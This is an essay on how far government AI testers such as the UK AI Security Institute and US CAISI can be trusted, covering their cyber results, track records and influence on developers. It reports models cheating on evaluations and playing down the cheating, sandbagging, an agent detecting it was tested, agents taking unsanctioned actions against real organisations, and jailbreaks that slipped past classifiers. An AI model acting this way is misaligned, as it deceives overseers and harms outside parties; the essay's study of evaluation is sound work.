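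The Parliament of Australia's *Expertise and public policy*, a guide for policymakers, recommends a similar set of questions for people who can't judge a claim themselves and must decide whom to believe. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* argues that in difficult cases this kind of assessment won't reliably give laypeople better justified beliefs. That may be true of a voter watching two scientists argue on television, but a government has more time and can hire people to request records and check them.

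### What the expertise consists of

AISI's expertise comes from several things that outsiders can check to very different degrees.

| Component | What AISI has | What outsiders can check |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | Researchers recruited from AI companies, universities and government | Publications and past employers |
| Compute | Money and machines for long or repeated runs | Budgets per attempt, where AISI reports them |
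| Test suites | Simulated networks, and benchmarks for behaviour such as escaping from a closed test environment | Published tests, but not the secret ones |
| Tools | Inspect and other software for running tests and reading the results | Nearly everything in the open-source versions |
| Secret knowledge | Help from government specialists in cyber security and weapons | Very little |

AISI reported having more than 30 technical researchers by May 2024, about six months after its founding. Their skill matters partly because they have to decide how hard to push a model before concluding that it cannot do something.

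A tester's compute budget also affects what it concludes about a model. Most tests cap how much text a model may process during a task. In 2026 AISI found that raising these caps changed which tasks models could solve and how fast the technology seemed to be advancing. A tester with a small budget may therefore judge a model harmless when it only needed a higher cap to finish the task. AISI has since released a tool that stops a test early when the result is already precise, which leaves more money for uncertain cases.

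AISI runs many of its tests in Inspect, software it made open source in April 2024. Researchers use Inspect to give a model instructions and tools, hold a conversation over many turns, and score the outcome, sometimes with another model as the marker. Because anyone can download Inspect, a critic who suspects an error in a published test can rerun it. Model markers can be wrong, and in 2025 AISI published a statistical method for checking their reliability.

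Private testers' clearest disadvantage is that they lack the government's classified knowledge of weapons. Governments therefore have the strongest reason to defer to the institute on weapons, the subject where outsiders are least able to catch its mistakes. Outside scientists with security clearance could review some of this work, but the public would then have to trust the reviewers.

### AISI's results and their limits

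The best-known 2026 result from the AI Security Institute (AISI) involves "The Last Ones", a simulated company network that an attacker must complete 32 steps to take over. AISI estimates that this would take a person 20 hours. In April, it reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had become the first model to take over the whole network, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts and completing 22 steps on average. On separate expert-level security puzzles, which no model could solve before April 2025, Mythos Preview succeeded 73 percent of the time.

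In May the AI Security Institute tested a later version of Mythos Preview, which finished the network attack "The Last Ones" in 6 of 10 attempts. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished it in 3 of 10. The later version of Mythos Preview also solved "Cooling Tower", a simulated industrial control system that no earlier model had solved, in 3 of 10 attempts.

A single success shows that a model can sometimes carry out a long attack in that environment, but measuring how often takes many more attempts. Three successes in ten are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 7 to 65 percent. The rise from three successes to six is also only weak evidence of progress. If the two versions were equally good and had nine successes between them in twenty attempts, the later version would get six or more of the nine by chance about 18 percent of the time. The Cooling Tower result is better evidence of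 improvement, since the earlier version never solved it.

The tests could not show whether Mythos Preview would succeed in attacking a well-defended company. The law firm Stephenson Harwood's *That Mythos moment* noted that the simulations had no active security team, no live monitoring and no penalty for setting off an alarm. It concluded that AISI had confirmed some of Anthropic's claims and refuted the most extreme fears. AISI was already building harder simulations with active defences, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*.

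In another study, the AI Security Institute (AISI) measured how far open-weight models, which anyone can download, lag behind the best closed ones at cyberattacks. It found a gap of 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. The size of the gap depended on the test. AISI reported that GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model from June 2026, performed about as well as February's Claude Opus 4.6 on narrow cyber tasks, but was closer to Opus 4.5, from the previous November, on other tests. Officials can use the study to estimate how long they have to prepare before a dangerous skill becomes freely available, though the next gap may be longer or shorter. Outsiders can check this result more easily than most, because they can download the open models.

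AISI's largest published study of persuasion appeared in *Science* in December 2025. Kobi Hackenburg, of AISI and the University of Oxford, and colleagues had 76,977 people in Britain talk with one of 19 language models about political issues, and measured the participants' opinions before and after. Extra training aimed at persuasion made the models up to 51 percent more persuasive, and instructions on how to argue made them up to 27 percent more persuasive. Adapting the argument to the individual had a much smaller effect. The methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate.

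The study had so many participants that chance is unlikely to explain the main effects, and random assignment makes it reasonable to conclude that the conversations changed people's opinions. But the participants were paid to take part, and a voter at home can close the window when a chatbot starts to argue. The study therefore could not establish how many votes a chatbot campaign would change.

### Building a record that outsiders can check

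Suppose an evaluation body has made 20 public predictions that others could later check, and that 18 were right and 2 wrong. Someone who began with no idea how reliable the body was, treating every rate from 0 to 100 percent as equally likely, can estimate its reliability with a rule that goes back to the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace. The rule adds one to the number of successes and two to the number of trials:

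(18 + 1) / (20 + 2) = 19/22, or about 86 percent.

Twenty predictions still leave plenty of doubt, and the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 70 to 97 percent.

Suppose another body has completed 40 evaluations and published none. A member of the public has no successes or failures to count, so the estimate stays at (0 + 1) / (0 + 2), or 50 percent. The body may be excellent, and officials who have read its work may know this, but the unpublished evaluations give everyone else no evidence of that. This is part of the harm that the White House's publication halt does to CAISI.

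Selective publication can make a record look better than it is. If the first body had made 40 predictions and withheld 20, of which 10 were right, its full record would be 28 out of 40, and the estimate would fall from 86 to 69 percent. A body can prevent this suspicion by announcing its tests in advance and reporting all of them. Predicting only easy things can also inflate a body's record, so readers have to look at what it predicted as well as how many predictions came true.

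AISI mostly reports measurements rather than forecasts, but some of its estimates can be checked against later results. In November 2025 it estimated that the length of the cyber tasks models could complete was doubling every 8 months. A later estimate was about half that, and Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then significantly outperformed the new trend too, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. AISI may have described the data correctly each time, but anyone who used its estimates as forecasts would have underestimated the pace of progress both times.

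AISI's warnings are hard for the public to judge. If AISI reports a weak safeguard and the developer repairs it, no attack follows, and the public can't tell whether the warning was correct. The developer can tell because it can reproduce the weakness, so companies may have better evidence of AISI's skill than voters do.

Even complete and public track records can mislead a whole community. In *Track Records*, Huang simulated scientists who estimated how often a coin lands heads by tossing it themselves, and who could all see how well the others had predicted past tosses. In one version the scientists relied only on their own tosses, while in the other they also partly adopted the views of colleagues with the best records. The second group ended up less accurate and worse at recognising its real experts, because its members converged too early on the opinions of a few. The model is very simple,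 but it suggests that governments should keep some testing independent even if one institute has the best record.

### Disputed tests, and models that notice them

A reliable tester can still give a wrong answer if the test doesn't measure what people think it does. AISI calls its main set of cyber tasks "narrow", since skill at isolated puzzles may not carry over to a real attack. Help Net Security's *Testing reveals Claude Mythos’s offensive capabilities and limits* quotes AISI as explaining that real attacks chain dozens of steps across several machines. AISI built the simulated networks for this reason. They are more realistic but take longer to run, so AISI has fewer attempts to draw conclusions from.

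Models also become too capable for existing tests. Help Net Security reported that by May 2026, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were succeeding almost every time on the longest tasks in the narrow set. When two models score close to 100 percent, the test can't show which is better or how much more either could do. AISI has to keep writing harder tasks, and scores on a new set are difficult to compare with scores on an old one. This makes a long track record harder to build in AI than in astronomy, where predicting eclipses remains the same task.

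Cheating can inflate a model's score, and in July 2026 AISI reported that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. Evaluators can catch this by reading the records of what a model did, but one long run produces more text than a person can easily review. AISI's researchers have built tools to search these records, so catching cheating depends partly on how reliable the tools are.

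A model might also recognise a test and behave differently. In April 2026 AISI put an open-source agent inside a closed environment on its own research platform and tried to hide where the agent was running. The agent still worked out AISI's name, inferred who one of its human operators was and reconstructed part of the institute's recent research. If an agent detects that safety testers are watching, its good behaviour is weaker evidence of how it will behave for a customer, though this test didn't show that the agent behaved differently as a result.

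A model could also hide what it can do, which researchers call sandbagging. AISI staff studied this in 2025 with a game in which one team trained five models, some of which deliberately underperformed, and another team tried to identify them. The second team could not reliably tell the underperforming models from the others. A low score on a dangerous task is therefore weaker evidence of what a model can do than a high score, because a model can fake failure much more easily than success.

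### Former colleagues and rival testers

Many of the people who know how to test frontier models learned at the companies that build them. In early 2024 AISI announced that it had recruited leaders from DeepMind and Oxford. Its chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, had led research teams at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, had worked at OpenAI.

Goldman's drug studies give a reason to worry about testers who used to work for AI developers. A tester may be kinder to former colleagues, or may hope to return to the company for a much higher salary. A tester who left on bad terms may be harsher instead. A subtler risk is that people trained in the same few places share assumptions about which dangers matter, so nobody on the team notices what is missing. AISI can reduce personal bias by keeping staff away from tests of their former employers, but that won't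 help much with shared assumptions. A ban on hiring from developers would probably do more harm by reducing expertise than good by increasing independence.

Private organisations do work similar to AISI's. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), an American non-profit, tests frontier models for dangerous abilities, and the research organisation Epoch AI compares models across many benchmarks. If developers and governments can go to METR, they need AISI less, except where the test requires secret knowledge. But rivals can also increase AISI's authority by confirming its findings.

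The dispute over Mythos Preview was a modest example of this. Sceptics said Anthropic had exaggerated the model's abilities, partly because GPT-5.5 did as well on a range of cyber benchmarks and no catastrophe had followed its launch. In *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped*, Epoch AI gathered all the public evidence it could find to settle the matter. AISI found that GPT-5.5 matched the first version of Mythos Preview on "The Last Ones", which fits the sceptics' comparison, but both models could still be dangerous. Epoch AI's review probably included AISI's published results, so it is probably not a fully independent confirmation of them.

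### When the tester makes the mistake

On 28 July 2026 AISI discovered that some of the agents it was testing had acted against real people and organisations on the internet. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), the agents took 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the 122 runs of a cyber evaluation. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. AISI found no evidence that the actions had caused real-world harm.

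AISI had made several mistakes. It had given the agents open internet access without dedicated real-time monitoring, and it admitted that it had not reconsidered this risk quickly enough as models improved. The behaviour began on 25 July, three days before a general security alert revealed it. In some runs, a badly configured prompt made the task appear impossible to solve within the rules. Staff stopped all the runs within about an hour of noticing the problem.

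The faulty prompts could have distorted AISI's measurements, because a model given wrong information about a task may score lower than it should. The failure to contain the agents does not by itself make the measurements wrong. AISI is adding checks that tasks are solvable and auditing past evaluations for similar behaviour that it may have missed.

The disclosure should raise trust only to the extent that a less honest body would have been less likely to make it. If a candid body discloses 90 percent of its serious errors and a secretive one 20 percent, someone who thought AISI equally likely to be either should, after the disclosure, put the chance that it is candid at 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.2), or about 82 percent. But people outside AISI had already seen some of the agents' activity, so even a secretive body might have disclosed the error before outsiders did. If a secretive body would have done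 so 60 percent of the time, the chance that AISI is candid falls to 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.6), or 60 percent.

The details AISI chose to include are better evidence of its candour than its decision to publish. Outsiders could have found the agents' public activity, but they could hardly have discovered the faulty prompts or AISI's slowness to reconsider the risk. The report also describes the episode as precisely the kind of behaviour that AISI exists to uncover. This description is flattering to AISI, since the evaluation was meant to compare two cyber simulations and the discovery was an accident.

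The software developer Willison (2026) wrote that AISI had "accidentally attacked other companies". The law firm Pinsent Masons reported that some commentators wondered whether this and similar incidents were a stunt to show off the developers' tools. A stunt seems unlikely here, because the report made AISI look careless. But press accounts such as Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* relied on the institute's own count of runs and actions. GitHub, the software platform where some of the activity took place, provided a little outside confirmation by finding that agents had broken its terms of service.

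AISI said it intended to have METR conduct an independent review, and that the two were still working out its scope. The review would be most useful if METR could read the complete records, choose its own questions and publish without AISI's approval. METR could then examine whether the agents knew they were dealing with real people, a question on which AISI said its own evidence was mixed.

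## Authority from repeated acceptance

Most officials who rely on AISI have not looked up its track record. They rely on it because colleagues and developers already do. An evaluation body with no power to compel anyone can gain considerable authority this way, but other people's reliance is good evidence that the body's work is sound only if some of them have checked it.

### From a citation to an expectation

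Acceptance could turn into authority in five steps. First, someone cites an evaluation body's finding, usually the developer in its system card. Second, a developer fixes a flaw the body found. Third, an agency or company changes a decision because of an assessment, for example by delaying a launch. Fourth, people come to expect an assessment before every major release. Fifth, a developer that launches without one has to explain why.

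Expectations are hard to observe until someone disappoints them, so four grades are enough to measure how far a body has got.

| Grade | What counts | What it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Cited | A developer, minister or agency reports the finding | Someone thought it worth mentioning |
| Flaw fixed | A developer changes its product in response | The evidence convinced the developer |
| Decision changed | A release, purchase or policy goes differently because of the assessment | Someone gave something up for it |
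| Absence noticed | People who had no part in the testing ask why there was none | Testing has become a norm |

Government AI evaluations have been cited many times and have led to a fair number of fixes, and in at least one clear case people noticed that a test was missing. There is no clear public case in which a company or agency changed a major decision because of a finding by AISI or CAISI. People therefore seem to have come to expect testing before its findings began to change major decisions. This is possible because a politician can ask why AISI did not test a model without knowing whether its tests have ever stopped anything.

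### What developers did with the findings

UK AISI announced in April 2024 that the British and American institutes had agreed to test models jointly and to share research and access. That autumn they tested Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release. They published their reports in November and December, too late for customers to use when the models launched. Nothing public suggests that the results changed either launch. These tests reached the first grade, and they mattered mainly because they showed that two governments could test an unreleased model together.

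By 2025 developers were fixing what the testers found. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* (2025), CAISI discovered two flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user. CAISI at first thought that attackers could not exploit the flaws because of other protections. It then combined them with an agent hijacking attack, and the combined attack got past those protections about half the time. A skilled attacker could have taken control of the agent's computer and impersonated the user on websites where the user had logged in. OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day.

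AISI worked with OpenAI for longer, from May 2025 until the release of GPT-5 that August. Its staff attacked prototypes of the safeguards against biological misuse, OpenAI strengthened them, and AISI attacked again. AISI sent more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports, some of which led OpenAI to change its products or retrain its classifiers, the programs that detect forbidden content. By the end, AISI needed sophisticated techniques to get past the whole system, and its attempts set off so many warnings that OpenAI would probably have banned an ordinary user for them.

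Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes a more demanding repair. Government testers found a universal jailbreak, an attack that works on many forbidden requests without redesign. It encoded the harmful exchange so that the classifiers missed it. Anthropic restructured its safeguards to address the whole class of weakness rather than block only that attack. The testers also found that the classifiers could miss harmful content if a message falsely claimed that a human had reviewed it, and Anthropic patched that flaw.

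OpenAI and Anthropic published these accounts on the same day. UK AISI then drew attention to them in *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security*, and CAISI did so in an update that credited its own research for the improvements. Four organisations vouched for the fixes, but all four had taken part in the work and had reasons to present it as a success. The accounts are believable because of their technical detail, and much less because four organisations repeated them.

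### The system cards of 2026

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) has separate sections on AISI's tests of the model's cyber capabilities, its willingness to sabotage safety research, how easily people can monitor its reasoning, and its safeguards. OpenAI published some unflattering findings, which suggests it wanted more than advertising from its testers. For example, AISI caught the model attempting to cheat in 12 percent of samples in its cyber evaluations, and found that the model often played down its cheating when it summarised its work for the user.

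AISI tested the model's safeguards over several rounds as OpenAI repaired them, and found universal jailbreaks for cyber misuse in every round, often within hours. Some let the model carry out long tasks such as developing exploits. Before launch, OpenAI worked to reproduce and mitigate the particular jailbreaks AISI had reported. It then released the model, although AISI expected further testing to turn up similar ones.

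That decision is easier to defend than it may appear, because AISI had advantages a criminal would lack. It could read the conversation monitor's reasoning, knew the exact wording of OpenAI's policies and saw immediately which messages the classifiers had flagged. A criminal would probably need much longer. OpenAI also argued that any model is likely to have some universal jailbreaks, so the aim is to make them slow and expensive to find. But The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reported that AISI had also found one for the previous model. OpenAI had fixed individual flaws without removing the underlying weakness.

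Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 also devotes four sections to AISI, covering cyber capabilities, safeguard robustness, the model's behaviour and the monitoring of its reasoning.

According to Transformer, neither company's card lists a vulnerability found by CAISI. Neither card's table of contents has a section on CAISI either. This is a recent change at OpenAI, whose previous card, for GPT-5.5 in April 2026, listed cyber evaluations by both institutes in its contents.

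OpenAI may still have valued CAISI's work even though the card did not include its results. The White House had halted CAISI's publications in June, and officials may have wanted to keep its results out of company documents too. CAISI may also have given its findings only to the government, or tested the model too late for the card.

### Whether officials act on the findings

If AISI has changed any official decision, it most likely did so at the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the British agency that advises organisations on defending their computers. The two bodies do work together. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats* reports that in 2025 they jointly supported programmes that reward outsiders for reporting ways around AI safeguards, but warned that developers would need good basic security and enough staff to deal with the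 reports. In spring 2026 they shared work on how defenders could use advanced AI.

The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) announced in October that AISI and the NCSC were working out how to respond to incidents involving AI agents. The government was also considering changes to its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill to protect hospitals and utilities from AI systems that escape human control. The timing suggests that AISI's own incident with agents that July may have influenced these plans, but other AI agents had broken into computer systems that summer, and the government might have acted without AISI.

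The NCSC uses AISI's expertise and helps to spread it, but no public case shows the NCSC changing a warning or a defence because of a particular AISI result, though there may be private cases. The UK government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet* says that AISI's findings will inform policy decisions, but it does not name any.

There is better evidence for the fourth grade. When Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without British testing, journalists and the leader of an opposition party noticed. eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* pointed out that Anthropic had let AISI test Mythos 5, which was also restricted to selected American organisations, and asked what was different this time. The question suggests that people had come to expect AISI to test Anthropic's models before release.

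The prime minister and AISI's director did most of the explaining, while Anthropic said little beyond who could use the model. If AISI had strong authority over developers, Anthropic would have had to justify itself. No customer is known to have refused to use Mythos 5.1 because AISI had not tested it.

The table grades the main cases. A dash means that there is no public evidence for that grade.

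| Case | Cited | Flaw fixed | Decision changed | Absence noticed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint tests of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1, 2024 | Yes | – | – | – |
| CAISI's flaws in ChatGPT Agent, 2025 | Yes | Yes, in one business day | – | – |
| AISI's work on OpenAI's biological safeguards, 2025 | Yes | Yes, repeatedly | – | – |
| Both institutes' attacks on Anthropic's classifiers, 2025 | Yes | Yes, with a redesign | – | – |
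| GPT-5.6 card, 2026 | AISI | Individual jailbreaks | No, OpenAI launched | CAISI's, by Transformer |
| Mythos 5 and Fable 5 card, 2026 | AISI | – | – | CAISI's, by Transformer |
| AISI and the NCSC, 2025–26 | Yes | – | – | – |
| Mythos 5.1, 2026 | No AISI test | – | – | AISI's, in Parliament and the press |

### When repetition carries no evidence

A hundred agencies may rely on an institute but have only two agencies' worth of evidence between them that it is reliable, which makes their agreement weaker evidence than it seems. *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (1992), by the economists Sushil Bikhchandani, David Hirshleifer and Ivo Welch, shows how this happens. In an information cascade, people sensibly copy those who decided before them, so later people learn nothing from their decisions.

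Suppose officials in different countries decide, one after another, whether to rely on an institute that is equally likely to be reliable or unreliable. Each official does a quick check that is right 70 percent of the time. Each can see what earlier officials decided, but not the results of their checks.

1. The first official has nothing else to go on and follows her own check. It is favourable, so she relies on the institute.
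2. The second official knows from this decision that the first check was favourable. If his own agrees, he relies on the institute too. If it doesn't, the two checks cancel out and he tosses a coin.
3. The third official sees that both relied on it. This would happen about 60 percent of the time with a reliable institute and 20 percent of the time with an unreliable one, so she puts the chance that it is reliable at 0.595 / (0.595 + 0.195), or 75 percent.

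If the third official's own check is unfavourable, her estimate of the chance that the institute is reliable falls to 57 percent. That is still better than even, so she relies on the institute whatever her check shows. The fourth official knows this, so he learns nothing from her decision. He is in the same position she was in, so he also relies on the institute, as does everyone after him. When the hundredth official decides, the evidence still supports only a 75 percent chance that the institute is reliable.

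Now suppose ten officials each check the institute and publish their findings, seven favourable and three unfavourable. The three unfavourable findings cancel three of the favourable ones, leaving four. Each of those multiplies the odds that the institute is reliable by 0.7 / 0.3, so the odds become about 30 to 1, a probability of 97 percent. The ten published findings, though mixed, are much better evidence than agreement among a hundred officials who copy others.

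Cascades are also fragile because they rest on very little evidence, so a small amount of new public information can reverse them. A body that everyone trusted because everyone else did can lose its standing after one embarrassing failure. AISI had such a failure when its agents acted against real people in July 2026. OpenAI still gave AISI GPT-6 Astra to test a few weeks later, perhaps partly because it had seen AISI's skill firsthand.

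Developers can reproduce AISI's jailbreaks, so their decision to keep sending models is evidence of its skill at attacking safeguards, although they also have other motives, such as good relations with the British government. A minister who mentions AISI's early access in Parliament, or a newspaper that repeats its success rates, adds almost no evidence. Such acceptance may still make the institute harder to ignore, but a later user who wants to know whether AISI is right should count only acceptance by people who could have discovered its errors.

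### Acceptance across borders

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science has ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. They founded it in 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. They adopted the present name at a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, and the United Kingdom has become the network's coordinator, according to Digital Watch's *Global network strengthens AI measurement and evaluation*.

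The network held three joint testing exercises in its first year, in November 2024, February 2025 and July 2025. Singapore, Japan and Britain led the second, which examined how well models follow safety rules in different languages, according to *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025) from Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources. A model may refuse a dangerous request in English but answer it in another language, and one institute is unlikely to have fluent testers in every language. The third exercise tested agents, including whether they leaked sensitive information. The AI Security Institute says this exercise was meant to refine shared testing methods.

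The United States is not listed as a participant in the second or third exercise, but it has been more active on methods. CAISI hosted the San Diego meeting and reported that the preliminary consensus there reflected many of its own efforts, including its draft guidance on automated tests (CAISI, 2026). It added that it would "continue to advocate for U.S. interests" in the network. This is normal for a government agency, but it gives other members a reason to check whether a proposed method favours American companies.

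In July 2026 the network finished its first guidance document, NAAIMES's *Best Practice* (2026), on the automated evaluation of language models. It covers how to choose a benchmark, keep test conditions comparable, draw out a model's abilities and decide what records to keep. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) describes it as complementing a NIST publication and expresses hope that agreed methods will make different evaluations easier to compare. If institutes in Seoul and London then got different results, they could tell whether they disagreed about the model or had run different tests.

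None of this obliges a government to accept another's results. Britain has made agreements or joint statements with the United States, Australia and Germany, but these concern cooperation and sharing research. No member appears to have promised to treat another's evaluation as a substitute for its own. In September, the White House reportedly asked that American officials see new models before AISI does. This suggests that it does not fully rely on AISI's testing, since a government that did would care less about who went first.

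The closest thing to shared reliance is a joint evaluation. In July 2026 AISI published an assessment, conducted with CAISI, which found that the Chinese model Kimi K3 trailed the leading closed American models at cyberattacks. Both governments could presumably see the underlying results, so neither had to take the other's word. The assessment also let some of CAISI's work reach the public while CAISI's own publications were halted.

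The two institutes also share tools. CAISI ran some of its tests of the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro on Inspect, AISI's open-source software. Sharing software is a practical kind of acceptance that saves money and makes results comparable. But an unnoticed error in Inspect could lead both institutes to the same wrong answer, which outsiders might mistake for independent confirmation.

### How people received CAISI's tests of Chinese models

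CAISI's evaluations of Chinese models are a hard test of acceptance because the American government has an interest in the results. The first, in September 2025, found DeepSeek's models behind American ones on measures including cost and adoption, as summarised in NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*. Commerce Secretary Lutnick warned that relying on DeepSeek's models was "dangerous and shortsighted", according to Ticong (2025), in *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*, but the finding already suited his policy.

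CAISI later evaluated another Chinese model, Kimi K2 Thinking, and gave it a "CCP alignment score" alongside its results in mathematics and cyber security. Customers might reasonably want to know whether a model repeats the Chinese Communist Party's positions, but including this score in the same report makes it easier for sceptics to dismiss the technical results as political too.

The most detailed disagreement concerns DeepSeek V4 Pro, which CAISI evaluated in April 2026. The figures in DeepSeek's technical report imply that the model was about as capable as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were then two months old. CAISI concluded that it was closer to GPT-5, which was eight months old. DeepSeek published its figures first, so they were not a reply to CAISI.

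CAISI reached its estimate with a method from educational testing, which treats models as students and tasks as exam questions. The chance that model *i* solves task *j* is

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − δⱼ)),

where θ is the model's ability and δ the task's difficulty. CAISI finds the values that best fit all the results and converts the abilities into points, with each 200 points tripling the odds of solving a given task. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. That difference multiplies the odds by about 12.5, so GPT-5.5 should solve about 93 percent of tasks that are hard enough for DeepSeek's model to solve only half.

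The two sides' numbers conflict less on public tests than their conclusions suggest.

| Benchmark | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (three competitions) | 96–97% | 92–95% |
| GPQA-Diamond, science questions | 90% | 91% |
| SWE-Bench Verified, software | 74% | 79% |
| PortBench, software (not public) | 44% | 60% |
| ARC-AGI-2, abstract reasoning (semi-private set) | 46% | 63% |
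| CTF-Archive-Diamond, cyber | 32% | 46% |

DeepSeek's model matched or beat Opus 4.6 in mathematics and came close on the science questions, but it fell well behind on the two tests whose questions were not public. The model may have learned from public questions or similar material, which would have made it look more capable than it was. Or the unpublished tests may measure skills on which American developers concentrate. CAISI also weighted its five fields equally, and the gap would be smaller if mathematics counted for most of the score. The cyber score is less certain than the rest because CAISI estimated it from a subset of the tasks.

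CAISI took several steps that should persuade a fair-minded sceptic. It chose its benchmarks before seeing the results, and it reproduced DeepSeek's own score on the science questions to check that it was running the model properly. It also published findings in DeepSeek's favour, including that V4 Pro was cheaper to run than a comparable American model on five of seven benchmarks, whereas the 2025 evaluation had found DeepSeek at a disadvantage on cost. Courts applying *Skidmore* look for this kind of care when they decide how much weight an agency's view deserves.

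AISI's study of open models, which included DeepSeek V4 Pro, provides a partial check. AISI estimated a gap of four to seven months, between DeepSeek's estimate of two and CAISI's of eight, though AISI looked only at cyber skills and CAISI at five fields. The two institutes agree on the direction of the gap but not on its exact size. Critics with enough computing power can also repeat the public tests.

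### Whether companies accept only cheap findings

A sceptic could say that developers give up very little by accepting the testers' work. Fixing a flaw in one business day takes little effort and improves the product, and citing AISI in a system card may even help sales. If companies follow testers only when it suits them, the testers have useful skills but little authority.

Gleave and his co-authors make a similar complaint in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, drawing on Gleave's experience of running FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models before release for many developers. They write that developers listen but dispute how serious a flaw is, decide alone when to fix it and never guarantee that they will act.

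Among the 2025 cases, Anthropic's redesign of its safeguards is the best answer to the sceptic, because it must have taken far more work than a patch. In August 2026, Anthropic also decided to pause some external cyber evaluations and tighten its monitoring, which eWeek reported in connection with the incident at AISI. This may be another answer, but Anthropic had reason to pause without AISI, because it had also discovered that its models had broken into real organisations during other tests.

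Neither case delayed a release. GPT-5.6's general release did come late, and OpenAI explained in an earlier version of the system card that it had shown its plans to the American government, which asked it to start with a small group of trusted partners. Transformer reported that CAISI was only peripherally involved in the decisions to delay and then approve the model. OpenAI was responding to a government that had other ways to put pressure on it, and there is no public evidence that a finding by either institute prompted the request.

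The treatment of Fable 5 also suggests that officials were not simply following the testers. Forkast reported that the American government disabled the model in June because of jailbreaks, lifted the controls on 1 July, and then let OpenAI release GPT-5.6 broadly, although AISI's findings suggested that GPT-5.6's jailbreaks might be more severe. If this report is roughly right, the government was more lenient with the model that had the worse test results, though the two are difficult to compare because AISI had privileged access to OpenAI's safeguards.

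The sceptic's case is still unproven, because delays can happen in private. A developer that expects AISI to find problems can add two weeks to its schedule before announcing a launch date, and nobody outside the company will know about the delay. Early testing is also meant to make delays unnecessary.

A suggestion from France's evaluation institute, INESIA, would help settle the question. It advises evaluators with limited resources to specify first which decision a test will inform, for whom, and what results would change the next step. A developer could do this publicly, for example by promising not to launch a model while AISI can still find a universal jailbreak within a day. OpenAI made no such promise for GPT-5.6. Its internal safety group made a recommendation, and the company itself decided that the safeguards were sufficient.

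## Older bodies that advised without power to compel

Government AI testers have existed for about three years, too short a time to show whether a body that cannot compel anyone can keep its authority for decades. Four other bodies have longer records. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates accidents and recommends changes that it can't order. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision writes banking standards that have no legal force. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had a weak role in approving drugs until a famous success helped strengthen it. The US Congress stopped funding its Office of Technology Assessment even though the office had a statute and respected experts.

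### The crash investigators

Congress created the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) in 1967 as part of the new Department of Transportation. In 1974 it moved the board out of the department, reasoning that investigators had to be "totally separate and independent" from the agencies they might need to blame. The board's staff can examine wreckage and subpoena records and witnesses. After investigating, the board can only make recommendations and argue for them, as the NTSB's *Responding to our Safety Recommendations* tells recipients.

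The U.S. Code's *§ 1135. Secretary of Transportation’s responses to safety recommendations* requires the Secretary to reply in writing within 90 days, saying whether the department will adopt a recommendation in full, in part or not at all. The reply must give a timetable for whatever the department adopts and reasons for whatever it refuses, and the public can read both. No law requires anyone to answer AISI or CAISI.

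The board's overall figures look impressive. The NTSB's *Annual Report to Congress 2025* gives an implementation rate of 82 percent for the more than 13,000 recommendations the board has closed. For those closed in 2025, the board rated 113 responses acceptable and 12 unacceptable, an acceptable rate of about 90 percent. In aviation, it rated 17 acceptable and 8 unacceptable, or 68 percent acceptable. The NTSB's *Safety Recommendations* web page lists fewer responses for the same year, 67 acceptable and 9 unacceptable, but the overall rate is nearly the same.

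The NTSB's *Safety Recommendation Acceptance Rates by Year* (2009) puts the acceptance rate for its recommendations between 80.5 and 82.5 percent in every year from 1988 to 2008. Results for single years would vary more than that, so these are probably running totals, which would hide a recent decline. The board also decides for itself whether a response is acceptable, and a recommendation that an agency leaves open for 15 years doesn't lower the rate until the board closes it. InvestigateTV's *Up in the Air* reviewed the board's records and found that nearly a quarter of the board's recommendations to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) over 25 years had ended as unacceptable or been replaced by a new one after another crash.

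The rate also mixes cheap changes with expensive ones. In 2022 a seaplane crashed in Washington State because a lock ring was missing from its tail controls, and all ten people aboard died. The manufacturer rewrote its maintenance manual so that mechanics fit a new ring each time, and the board closed the matter in April 2026. The evidence was clear and the repair was cheap, which is also true of many of the flaws that developers fix for AISI.

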